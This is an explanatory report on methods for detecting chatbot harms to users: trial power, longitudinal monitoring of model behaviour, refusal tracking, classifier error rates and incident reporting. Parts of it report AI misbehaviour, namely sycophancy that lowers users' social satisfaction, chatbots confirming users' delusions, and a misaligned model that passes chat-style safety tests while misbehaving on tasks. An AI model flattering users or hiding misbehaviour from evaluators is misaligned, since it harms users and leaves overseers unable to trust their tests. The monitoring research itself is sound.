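Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download. Because they ran it themselves, no company could update it halfway through, and another team could repeat the experiment on the same model. But the model was old and fairly small, and they describe it as several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems.

To relate their experiment to commercial products, the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly each sought a relationship with the user, using the experiment's scale from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28. The experimental variant at 0.5 produced the most attachment, so commercial models were not far from the level with the largest effect, and they were getting warmer each year. A regulator could place a new model on the same scale within days.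 However, an AI system did the scoring, and two models with the same score might still affect people differently.

Trials of commercial products are harder to tie to a specific model. Guingrich and Graziano do not state which model Replika used during their 21-day trial, so readers can't check how similar today's Replika is to the version tested. They do identify the model in the trial by Fang and colleagues as GPT-4o.

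### What no cases among 1,000 people means

Short trials are usually too small to detect rare harms. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for a month and none has a psychotic episode. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the result is compatible with a rate of up to about three in 1,000. Dividing three by the number of participants is a quick way to estimate this limit when a study finds no cases.

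At the top of that range, a billion users would include three million cases. Researchers would need to find no cases among 300,000 participants to bring the limit down to one in 100,000.

Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a session and report harm, and people used it only for technical problems. Among the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, the absence of harm reports is compatible with a true reporting rate of up to about 0.15% over the month. That limit covers only harm that a person would notice and report with the button. The participants also came from the general population, and the researchers cite reports of mental health crises among vulnerable users as evidence that some people can come to serious harm.

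When a harm also happens without chatbots, researchers need a comparison group and more participants. If one person in 1,000 would have a crisis in a given month without using a chatbot, and a chatbot doubles that risk, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies' usage logs cover far more people but have no randomised comparison group.

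### Why slow harms need longer trials

Slow harms are hard to detect early because they start small. To compare the averages of two equal groups, researchers can estimate the number of people they need in each group as

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Because *d* is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

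Suppose a chatbot makes people lonelier by 0.01 standard deviations a month:

| Length of use | Total effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 3 months | 0.03 | 17,400 |
| 12 months | 0.12 | 1,090 |
| 24 months | 0.24 | 270 |

After two years, the harm would be slightly larger than the 0.20 standard deviation drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found sycophancy caused. After one month, it would be too small for almost any research team to detect. If people's loneliness scores at the start and end had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the starting scores would reduce the number of people the one-month trial needed from 157,000 per group to about 80,000, which is still far more than any of the four trials had.

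The formula also helps in interpreting a null result. With groups of 78 and 77 people, Guingrich and Graziano had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The imagined harm would take almost four years to grow that large. Kirk and colleagues could detect much smaller effects. For social health, their 95% confidence interval for relationship-seeking chatbots ran from a loss of 0.02 standard deviations to a gain of 0.10. That is good evidence against a large effect within four weeks, but the interval still includes a loss of 0.01.

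The interval is equally consistent with a small benefit, so it does not show that a slow harm exists. Also, few effects grow at a constant rate for two years. People might adapt after three months, or quit.

A harm concentrated in a few people also produces a small average effect. If a chatbot made 2% of its users lonelier by half a standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would again be 0.01 standard deviations. Researchers who suspect that, say, recently bereaved people are at risk can recruit them and look for the larger effect. Searching through many subgroups afterwards is less reliable. Li and colleagues warn that averages can hide a harmed group, but also that poorly designed subgroup analyses produce false findings.

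### Effects that spread from person to person

A trial that assigns individuals compares people who live in the same society. Comparing the two groups can't reveal a change that affects both, as it would if chatbots changed life for everyone. For example, if teenagers began spending their evenings with chatbots and stopped arranging to meet, a girl who never used one would still find her friends less available. If this made every teenager lonelier by 0.20 standard deviations, and users by a further 0.02, the effect measured in a trial would be only 0.02. A longer trial of the same design would have the same problem.

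In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) describe several ways that changes in individuals could add up to changes in society. At work, AI may let some employees produce more, which leads employers to expect more from everyone, until using AI becomes a practical necessity. A trial that gave AI to half the staff could show that it saved them time but would miss the rise in workload once everyone had it. In social life, people who get used to one-sided conversations with AI may weaken shared expectations of give and take. Denton and colleagues base these arguments on a review of other research, and much of what they say about society is conjecture.

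Trials of individuals can also overstate the benefit of widespread use. An applicant who writes a cover letter with AI may get more interviews because the other applicants did not use it. If everyone used it, the advantage could vanish, even though the trial measured it correctly.

One remedy is to assign whole communities to each group. Researchers might give a chatbot to every pupil in some schools and to none in others, so that comparing the schools also captures effects on friends. This takes more people, because pupils at the same school resemble each other. With 100 pupils per school and a typical degree of resemblance (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the two-year example would need about 1,600 pupils per group, or 17 schools, instead of 270 pupils. It would also be hard to carry out, since most pupils in either group can open a chatbot on their own phones.

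### What short studies do well

Short studies work well when the harm is quick. If a chatbot gives a suicidal user dangerous advice, researchers can find this in one conversation. Eight weeks was enough for the laboratory-novice trial because it measured what people could do with AI that summer. In one of their single-session studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. The effect was small (0.18 standard deviations) and doesn't show how those conversations would go, but one session was enough to change what people expected.

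Short studies are also good for finding out how an effect works, because researchers can change one feature of a chatbot and hold the rest constant. In the three-week trial, sycophancy lowered people's satisfaction with their social interactions from 5.70 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral chatbot. The researchers had registered this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. People did not spend less time with others. One possible explanation for the drop in satisfaction was that the chatbot had taken people's side in quarrels and left them thinking worse of those they had quarrelled with. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people and found that a sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more.

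The researchers favour a different explanation, that people judge their friends against a chatbot that seems to understand them almost as well. People in the neutral group felt better understood by humans than by the chatbot, with a gap of 0.56 points, and in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. But the researchers did not randomise the gap itself, so something else that sycophancy changed could be responsible.

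Knowledge of this kind can outlast a model version. An evaluator can measure how sycophantic next month's model is without recruiting participants, and if it flatters people as much as the chatbot in the trial did, the evaluator has reason to expect a similar effect. The evaluator can't be sure, because the new model might remember past conversations, which the chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not.

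Comparisons between designs may be the most useful thing short trials offer a company or regulator. A developer choosing between two chatbot personalities needs to know which is worse, not whether people would be better off without a chatbot, and a few weeks can be enough to reveal a difference. Asking users which they prefer is not a substitute. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. That style left people less satisfied with their social lives after three weeks.

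## Recording how AI systems behave over time

A test of a chatbot's sycophancy needs no participants, so researchers can repeat it every week and keep a dated record of when the chatbot's behaviour changes. This is a form of continuous monitoring, which means measuring at regular intervals, with no planned end, to detect change.

The researchers first choose a set of questions and fix the wording. One might be a message from a teenager who says she would rather talk to the chatbot tonight than go to a friend's party. They put the questions to each system on a schedule and store every answer in full, with the date and model version. Then they score the answers, here by whether the chatbot encourages her to go to the party, and flag any change too large to be chance. If the share of encouraging answers fell from 80% to 50% after an update, the researchers would know within a week.

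Methods for recording how AI systems behave over time are still immature. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and reviewed 87 papers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list detecting gradual change as an unsolved problem and how often to measure as an open question.

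### Why nobody can make the record later

Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that researchers cannot find out later how a system would have answered a question nobody asked at the time. Downloadable models are an exception, because researchers can keep a copy and question it years later, but most people use commercial products, whose old versions disappear.

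*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how quickly the models in a study can become unavailable. In September 2025, Facchini had four models decide how much to invest in a start-up whose invented founders differed only in name and university. A year later, Google and Mistral had each retired one of the models, and the platform hosting DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it from the service used for the first test.

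The fourth was a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a version that is meant to stay fixed. Its decisions had changed even though its name was the same and the prompts were byte-identical. In 2025 it gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more money than founders with white American names, but a year later this gap had vanished. The advantage for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37. Across all nine differences that Facchini measured, the overall pattern changed by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005). Facchini repeated the test five weeks later and detected no further change.

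OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model or served a different model under the same name. Facchini cannot tell which, and the 2025 test did not save the model name returned with each answer. Later tests recorded both the name requested and the name returned.

Researchers also need to save companies' changelogs, because responses may not show which model produced them. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it disclosed in a changelog but not in the model's responses. Researchers can't rely on having time to prepare before a company withdraws a model, either. OpenAI and Mistral both had a stated policy of giving six months' notice, but each gave three months for the model that Facchini had tested.

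Undisclosed changes to AI systems are an old problem. Facchini cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large differences between the two versions of each model in how it handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models.

### Four difficulties and how to design for them

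Metaxa and Engler describe large language models as dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised. Each of these properties makes monitoring difficult and requires a different design feature in the monitoring system.

A model's answers vary by chance, and they can also change when the company changes the model. To tell these apart, researchers need to ask each question several times on each date. Metaxa and Engler suggest 15 to 25 repeats, based on preliminary research. Researchers also need to record the model's settings. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a model trained partly on harmful medical advice gave answers that looked unaffected when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, its answers became steadily worse as the share of harmful training data rose. A company that shortened the reasoning to save money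 could expose such a problem without altering the model.

Many AI answers disappear unless someone records them. Google's AI-written search summaries are lost when the user closes the page, and so are ChatGPT conversations held without logging in. Researchers who save only a score, such as "refused", can't go back and study the answers themselves when new questions come up. If they save the full text, they can later check whether refusals were also becoming ruder, or correct a scoring error made two years earlier.

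Most people use AI models through products that add standing instructions, safety filters and search tools. Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, which lets a computer send thousands of questions but leaves out much of the product. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) found that the same coding model could behave differently depending on the software it ran in. A sensible compromise is to send all the questions through the programming interface and a smaller sample through the consumer app. The app sample is slower to collect, and Metaxa and Engler warn that some companies may take legal action against such research.

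Chatbots remember their users, so a new account with no history may get a different answer from one that has discussed a divorce for six months. To measure this, researchers can set up accounts that differ in one respect, such as stated age, and ask the same questions from each. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) made a similar comparison without lasting accounts. It put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024, and tested how much the answers changed when the prompt included demographic details. A realistic six-month history takes six months to build, so researchers have to start those accounts before they know which update will matter.

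### AI Watchman

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, the most detailed example of a system that records how AI models behave over time. AI Watchman tracks how often models refuse to reproduce ordinary encyclopaedia text about social issues.

The team took 401 topics from the research areas of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched these 421 topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results. AI Watchman sends a model the words "repeat after me" followed by each page. It counts a refusal if the answer contains an error code or a listed phrase such as "I can't repeat".

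It tests GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 every two weeks, along with DeepSeek in both English and Chinese. Every week it tests OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that checks text for harmful content. ChatGPT is not available through the programming interface, so the team approximated its behavior by counting a page as refused if either the filter or the GPT model rejected the page. This approximation leaves out ChatGPT's standing instructions and its memory of the user.

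Between July and September 2025, overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but the rates for some topics changed sharply. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. OpenAI announced no change in its policy on abortion.

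Dai and colleagues note that the first rise coincided with news of ceasefire talks in Gaza, and the second with a Texas bill against abortion medication, which passed on 3 September. They say the patterns could come from randomness or unrelated updates, and do not claim that either event caused a policy change. The rise on Israel appeared in GPT-4.1 but not in GPT-5 or the moderation endpoint, which would be odd if OpenAI had adopted a company-wide rule.

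The dates are also too imprecise to link answers to a particular day's news. One round of questions takes about ten days, and the system dates each answer by when its batch finished, so an answer dated 2 September could have been given in late August.

A refusal is also not necessarily political. Nearly 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, although the model repeated hundreds of longer pages. Few people ask a chatbot to recite a Wikipedia article, so the results are weak evidence of how it would answer a woman who asked where she could get an abortion.

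### When to raise an alarm

Monitoring produces a stream of small ups and downs, and researchers need a rule for deciding which to investigate. Suppose a model usually refuses 10% of questions on a topic, and they collect 500 independent answers each week. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the measured rate, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points.

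A common rule is to raise an alarm when the rate is more than three standard errors from its usual value. Here the usual value is 10% and three standard errors are about four percentage points, so the alarm goes off above 14% or below 6%.

If nothing has changed, the rate will fall outside these limits about 0.27% of the time. A system that follows 200 topics for 52 weeks makes 10,400 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about 28 alarms a year (10,400 × 0.0027), counting both rises and falls. A journalist could probably find a news event to match each one.

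The rule also misses small changes. If the true refusal rate rose to 16%, the alarm would go off in about 89% of weeks. If it rose to 12% and stayed there, the alarm would go off in only about 8% of weeks, so the first alarm would take about 12 weeks on average. These figures apply only if researchers know the usual rate from a long run of earlier answers. If they had only the previous week for comparison, they would have to allow for chance variation in both weeks, and the limit would widen from 4 points to 5.7.

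Fewer answers make the limits much wider. GPT-5's 20% refusal rate on abortion came from two newly refused pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", which implies that the topic had ten pages. AI Watchman asks about each page once per round. The Israel topic also had at most ten pages, so its rise from 20% to 60% was at most four extra refusals. With ten answers and a usual rate of 20%, the upper limit would be 58%. The 60% rate is only just above that limit, and the formula is unreliable for so few answers.

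### Confirmation runs

After an alarm, researchers should ask the same questions again and report a finding only if the second result is also outside the limits. If each of the 28 chance alarms a year led to a fresh set of 500 independent answers, each repeat would have about a 0.135% chance of falling beyond the limit in the same direction. The system would then report a false change about once every 26 years (28 × 0.00135 ≈ 0.04 a year).

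Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the page "Abortion" another 100 times. It explicitly refused 88 times and avoided the request in other ways 12 times. It refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though that page had not been among the earlier refusals.

The reruns are good evidence that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages in September, but weaker evidence that it had started recently, because nobody had sent it the same pages 100 times in July. A model that refuses a page three times in four will still accept it in a single test a quarter of the time. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion "did likely increase", which seems about right. They don't describe any such reruns for Israel.

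Dai and colleagues estimate that running every test once a week for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 in fees. Running each test 15 to 25 times a week would raise the cost to roughly $170,000 to $360,000. A small team might do better to ask fewer questions more often, or to repeat tests only on topics where a result raises an alarm. If it repeats tests only after an alarm, it will still have a poor estimate of how often the behavior occurred before the change.

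### Why 500 answers may count as fewer

The alarm calculation assumes that answers are independent, but answers to repeated prompts are not fully so. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Its average score showed no overall trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation and together moved the score by up to 14% of the full scale. One possible reason is that companies use cheaper ways of running a model when demand is high, though the researchers tested only one task and could not observe OpenAI's servers.

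Answers collected in the same hour therefore tend to be correlated. Suppose researchers gather their 500 answers in 50 batches of ten, and answers within a batch have a correlation of 0.1. The 500 answers then carry as much information as about 260 independent ones (500 ÷ 1.9). If the researchers kept the 14% and 6% limits, they would get about 300 false alarms a year instead of 28. Spreading the questions over different hours and days helps, as does keeping the same timetable each week. A confirmation run should start promptly, in case the change is brief, and continue for several days so that it doesn't only sample the conditions of one busy afternoon.

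Different wordings of the same question don't provide independent evidence. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question in two of the tests and treated the underlying question as the unit of evidence, because a model that accepts being shut down in one wording will probably accept it in another. Facchini's results show how much the choice of unit can matter. The fall in the advantage for elite universities was statistically significant when Facchini counted each of the 5,400 answers per test separately (*p* = 0.029 after correction for multiple tests), but far from significant when the unit was the 36 founders' names (*p* = 0.585).

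Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by measuring the noise directly. Kaplan took two separate samples from an unchanged model and compared them as if they came from different versions, so any difference had to be noise. A monitoring team could make the same comparison on several days at the start and set its alarm limits from the differences it observed.

### Questions and scorers that go out of date

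Asking the same questions each time makes results comparable, but the questions become outdated. AI Watchman's pages date from June 2025, and GPT models sometimes refused pages on the grounds that they described events after the end of their training data. A newer model trained on later data might repeat those pages, so the refusal rate would fall even if OpenAI had not changed what it allowed.

Published questions can also leak into training data, or a company can train on them deliberately. The model then does well on the test without behaving better elsewhere. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks. Researchers can keep some questions secret, and if scores improve only on the public ones, leakage is a likely explanation.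 When they replace old questions, they should run the old and new sets together for a while so that they don't mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

Scoring can fail in the same way. When GPT-5 arrived, Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases, because with the old one they would have counted some of its refusals as compliance. Even the new list misses answers that avoid the request without saying so. When asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead produced text that called the island an "inalienable part of China". Because AI Watchman leaves such answers out of its refusal rate, some of the drop in that rate between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may reflect a change in how the models refuse.

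How much of the scoring can safely be automated depends on the question. Parikh scores one-word replies by exact match and uses AI judges for answers that need interpretation. For each category, Parikh reports how often the judges agree with a human annotator. For coding agents, Parikh records the agent's actions separately from its own account of them.

An AI judge is a model, so its developer may update or withdraw it. If a new judge is stricter, every system will seem to get worse on the same day. Kaplan argues that a judge can be imperfect as long as its errors stay the same, because they cancel out when researchers compare two dates. This works unless the systems' behavior changes only in ways the judge cannot detect. Researchers can keep the judge fixed by using a downloadable model, and can have any replacement rescore a sample of old answers before it takes over. Rescoring requires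 the full text of those answers, which is another reason to keep it.

### From changed answers to harmed people

A well-kept record can establish that a chatbot began to answer differently in a certain week, but not that anyone was worse off. Mitchell and colleagues make this distinction when they call on researchers to move from evaluating generated text to measuring changes in people's behaviour.

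Even if the chatbot in the invented example really did stop encouraging the teenager to go to the party, the researchers wouldn't know how many users received the new answers or what those users did next, because the researchers wrote the questions themselves. Perhaps few teenagers ask it such things, or those who ask go to the party anyway, but the change could also matter a great deal if it keeps many at home. Finding out requires data from users, including analysis of real conversations. The record can still help by dating the change, which lets other researchers compare users before and after it.

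## Monitoring harm among users

Researchers have four main sources of data on whether AI systems harm people: the conversation logs that AI companies keep, reports of individual incidents, health and payroll records, and regular surveys.

| Source | Question it answers | Speed | Who it covers | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | How often do conversations show signs of a harm? | Days | Users of one company's product | Misses whatever users don't type, and automated sorting makes mistakes |
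| Incident reports | What harms has nobody thought to look for? | Days to months | People who blame an AI system and know where to report it | Rises with news coverage |
| Health and payroll records | Did people need treatment or lose work? | Weeks to years | Patients or employees in one system | Staff may not ask about AI or write it down |
| Regular surveys | How common is a kind of use, or a problem, in the population? | Weeks to months | Users and non-users | People misremember, and some refuse to answer |

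Suppose an update makes a chatbot more willing to go along with delusions. Within a week, the company could find more such conversations in its logs. A mother might report her son's breakdown to a public registry, and researchers could later check psychiatric records to see whether more patients mention chatbots. They could also use a survey to estimate how many adults discuss their mental health with a chatbot, but it would probably be too small to detect the breakdowns. If seven users in 10,000 had a breakdown, a survey of 2,000 users would include one or two of them.

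### Estimating a rate from conversation logs

Companies use automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, because no research team could read a million conversations and most users would not want it to.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used this method on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The team came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential". The analysis had five steps:

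1. The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.
2. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. It also discarded conversations in which the user had malicious intent.
3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" against written descriptions. For beliefs, "severe" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion, for example about a government plot, or supplied fabricated information.
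4. Opus 4.5 then wrote structured summaries of how Claude and the user had behaved.
5. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group using illustrative phrases but no verbatim quotations.

The researchers could then work from rates and group descriptions without reading the conversations. One description covers users who repeatedly asked for romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word.

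This protects users but leaves out detail. Rao and colleagues cite the developers of Clio, the tool behind this analysis, on this trade-off. Individuals are hidden in a description of thousands of people, but they might be identifiable if it covers only three people with an unusual delusion. The same method can answer other questions, and Anthropic has since run a pilot in which Claude answers fixed questions from outside researchers about sampled conversations.

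### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

Sharma and colleagues rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. Severe potential to distort moral judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

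The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A company that attracted more programmers would see its overall rate fall even if its chatbot treated lonely people no better.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, not just the potential for it, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but classification errors could also inflate the figures.

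OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for users as well as messages. The last column below applies them to 800 million weekly users, the approximate number that Sharma and colleagues cite for ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
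| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users fall into more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. Readers also can't rank the two companies by comparing 0.07% of users with 0.076% of conversations, because a person may have dozens of conversations in a week and the companies defined different harms.

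OpenAI notes that mental health symptoms exist in every society. Its figures include no comparison with similar people who don't use the chatbot, so they can't show how many cases ChatGPT causes.

OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, but this doesn't measure the effect on users.

### Why most flagged conversations can be false alarms

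When a harm is rare, even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless conversations. Its accuracy consists of sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and specificity, the share of harmless conversations it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of all conversations that are true cases.

Take a million conversations, a prevalence of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
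|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, about 8%, are true cases. If the company published the flagged share as the rate of harm, it would report 1.09%, nearly 11 times the true rate.

A company that knows its classifier's accuracy can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

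Here the correction gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%. But a small error in the estimate of specificity can change the result substantially. If the company believed that specificity was 99.05% instead of 99%, it would calculate a rate of about 0.15%, roughly one and a half times the true rate. To measure specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, it would need people to label about 150,000 harmless conversations.

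Having clinicians check a random sample of the flagged conversations is cheaper. If they read 500 and found 41 true cases, or 8.2%, the company could multiply that by the flagged rate of 1.09% to get 0.089%. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% to allow for missed cases again gives about 0.1%. Because the clinicians would be reading private conversations, the company would need users' permission or would have to remove identifying details first.

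A second classifier can also help. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, running it on the flagged conversations would leave 810 true cases and about 100 false ones. In practice, two classifiers often make the same mistakes; for example, both could wrongly flag a novelist who is writing a persecuted character.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, saying that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of true cases. The error rate can be higher when counting users instead of messages. If a company counted anyone with at least one flagged message, a classifier that wrongly flagged one message in 100,000 would falsely count about 0.1% of the users who sent 100 messages a week. That is more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, although OpenAI does not say that it counts users this way.

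Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of their classifier's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". If the analysis wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 1,300 as severe, errors alone could produce the 0.076% figure for beliefs. The small model used for screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

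False alarms also make trends harder to see. If the prevalence in the table doubled to 0.2%, the flagged rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%, an increase of about 8%.

### Trends, and harm that builds up slowly

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues could not look back through them. They instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025.

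Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the rise, but it took several months, and the researchers doubt that new models explain all of it. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or the mix of people who rate conversations may have changed. The share can also rise if other complaints fall. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and another 500 are complaints about simple errors, a better model that halves those complaints raises the worrying share from 5% to 6.7%, even though the number of worrying conversations stays the same.

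The ratings also show why companies can't rely on users to point out these problems. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were less positive about messages they had sent and regretted, presumably because they knew something had gone wrong.

Another limitation is that the classifier judged each conversation separately. Mitchell and colleagues noted that a worrying pattern may be visible only across several conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. OpenAI also describes recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as a long-term challenge. Companies could link a user's conversations and classify the whole sequence, but they would have to keep and analyse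 far more private information about each person.

### Incident reports

Classifiers detect only harms that researchers have defined in advance. Incident reports come from people who think something went wrong, so they can reveal harms that nobody was looking for.

In Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho propose a national system through which AI developers and users would submit structured reports of failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour. Regulators could use the reports to spot problems that testing before release missed, and to write rules only where a gap exists. Medicines regulators already collect reports of suspected side effects in much the same way. Gailmard and colleagues argue that governments could start small and expand the system without massive new spending or a new agency.

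Some see social media as a warning for AI. Platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically, so policymakers knew little about the harms until there was a crisis. Most information about how AI systems perform after release is likewise held privately.

A report about a chatbot should also give the date, the product and any model name shown, so that readers can identify the model version. It should say whether memory was on and, if the user agrees, include the relevant part of the conversation.

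Rao and colleagues name three existing public registries: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each uses its own criteria, so their totals can't simply be combined or compared. Participants at the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, collects accounts from people who have experienced delusions linked to chatbots, and from their families. Etienne Brisson founded it after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the project has almost 450 cases from 31 countries. Only about 5% of the conversations began with someone seeking therapy. Brisson acknowledges that people choose whether to submit a case, so that figure may not hold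 for everyone affected.

These accounts can still help researchers understand how a harm develops. Jared Moore of Stanford and colleagues drew partly on the project's collection for two preprints, which analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. According to Mills Rodrigo, they found that both the user and the chatbot contributed to the delusion, and that the chatbot sustained it over time. We can't tell from these findings how often this happens, because they come from 19 people who came forward.

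### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act counts deaths and serious harm to health as serious incidents, so a suicide that a chatbot contributed to could qualify.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law is mainly about catastrophes, such as a loss of control over a model that results in injuries, so it would not pick up a gradual rise in loneliness among users.

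A second California law, as enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to a crisis service. The number will be hard to interpret unless operators also publish how many people used the product. More referrals could mean that more users were in crisis, that the product had more users, or that the operator had become better at recognising a crisis.

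### The denominator problem

The denominator is the number of users or conversations among which the counted harms occurred. Without it, a rising number of reports can accompany a falling rate of harm. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = users × rate of harm × share of harmed people who report it

If a chatbot has a million users and one in 1,000 comes to harm in a year, 1,000 people are harmed. If 10% of them report it, a registry receives 100 reports. The next year the chatbot has two million users, 20% of harmed people report it after a year of press coverage, and the registry receives 300 reports. Reports have tripled, but the number of harmed people has risen only from 1,000 to 1,500, and the rate of harm has fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 1,000 users.

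The 300 reports therefore represent 1,500 harmed people (300 ÷ 0.20), or 0.075% of the two million users, down from 0.1%. The rate fell by a quarter because reports tripled while the number of users and the share of harmed people who report each doubled (3 ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.75).

The number of people harmed still rose by half, from 1,000 to 1,500. A regulator deciding whether the product has become safer should look at the rate of harm, but a health service planning for patients needs the total.

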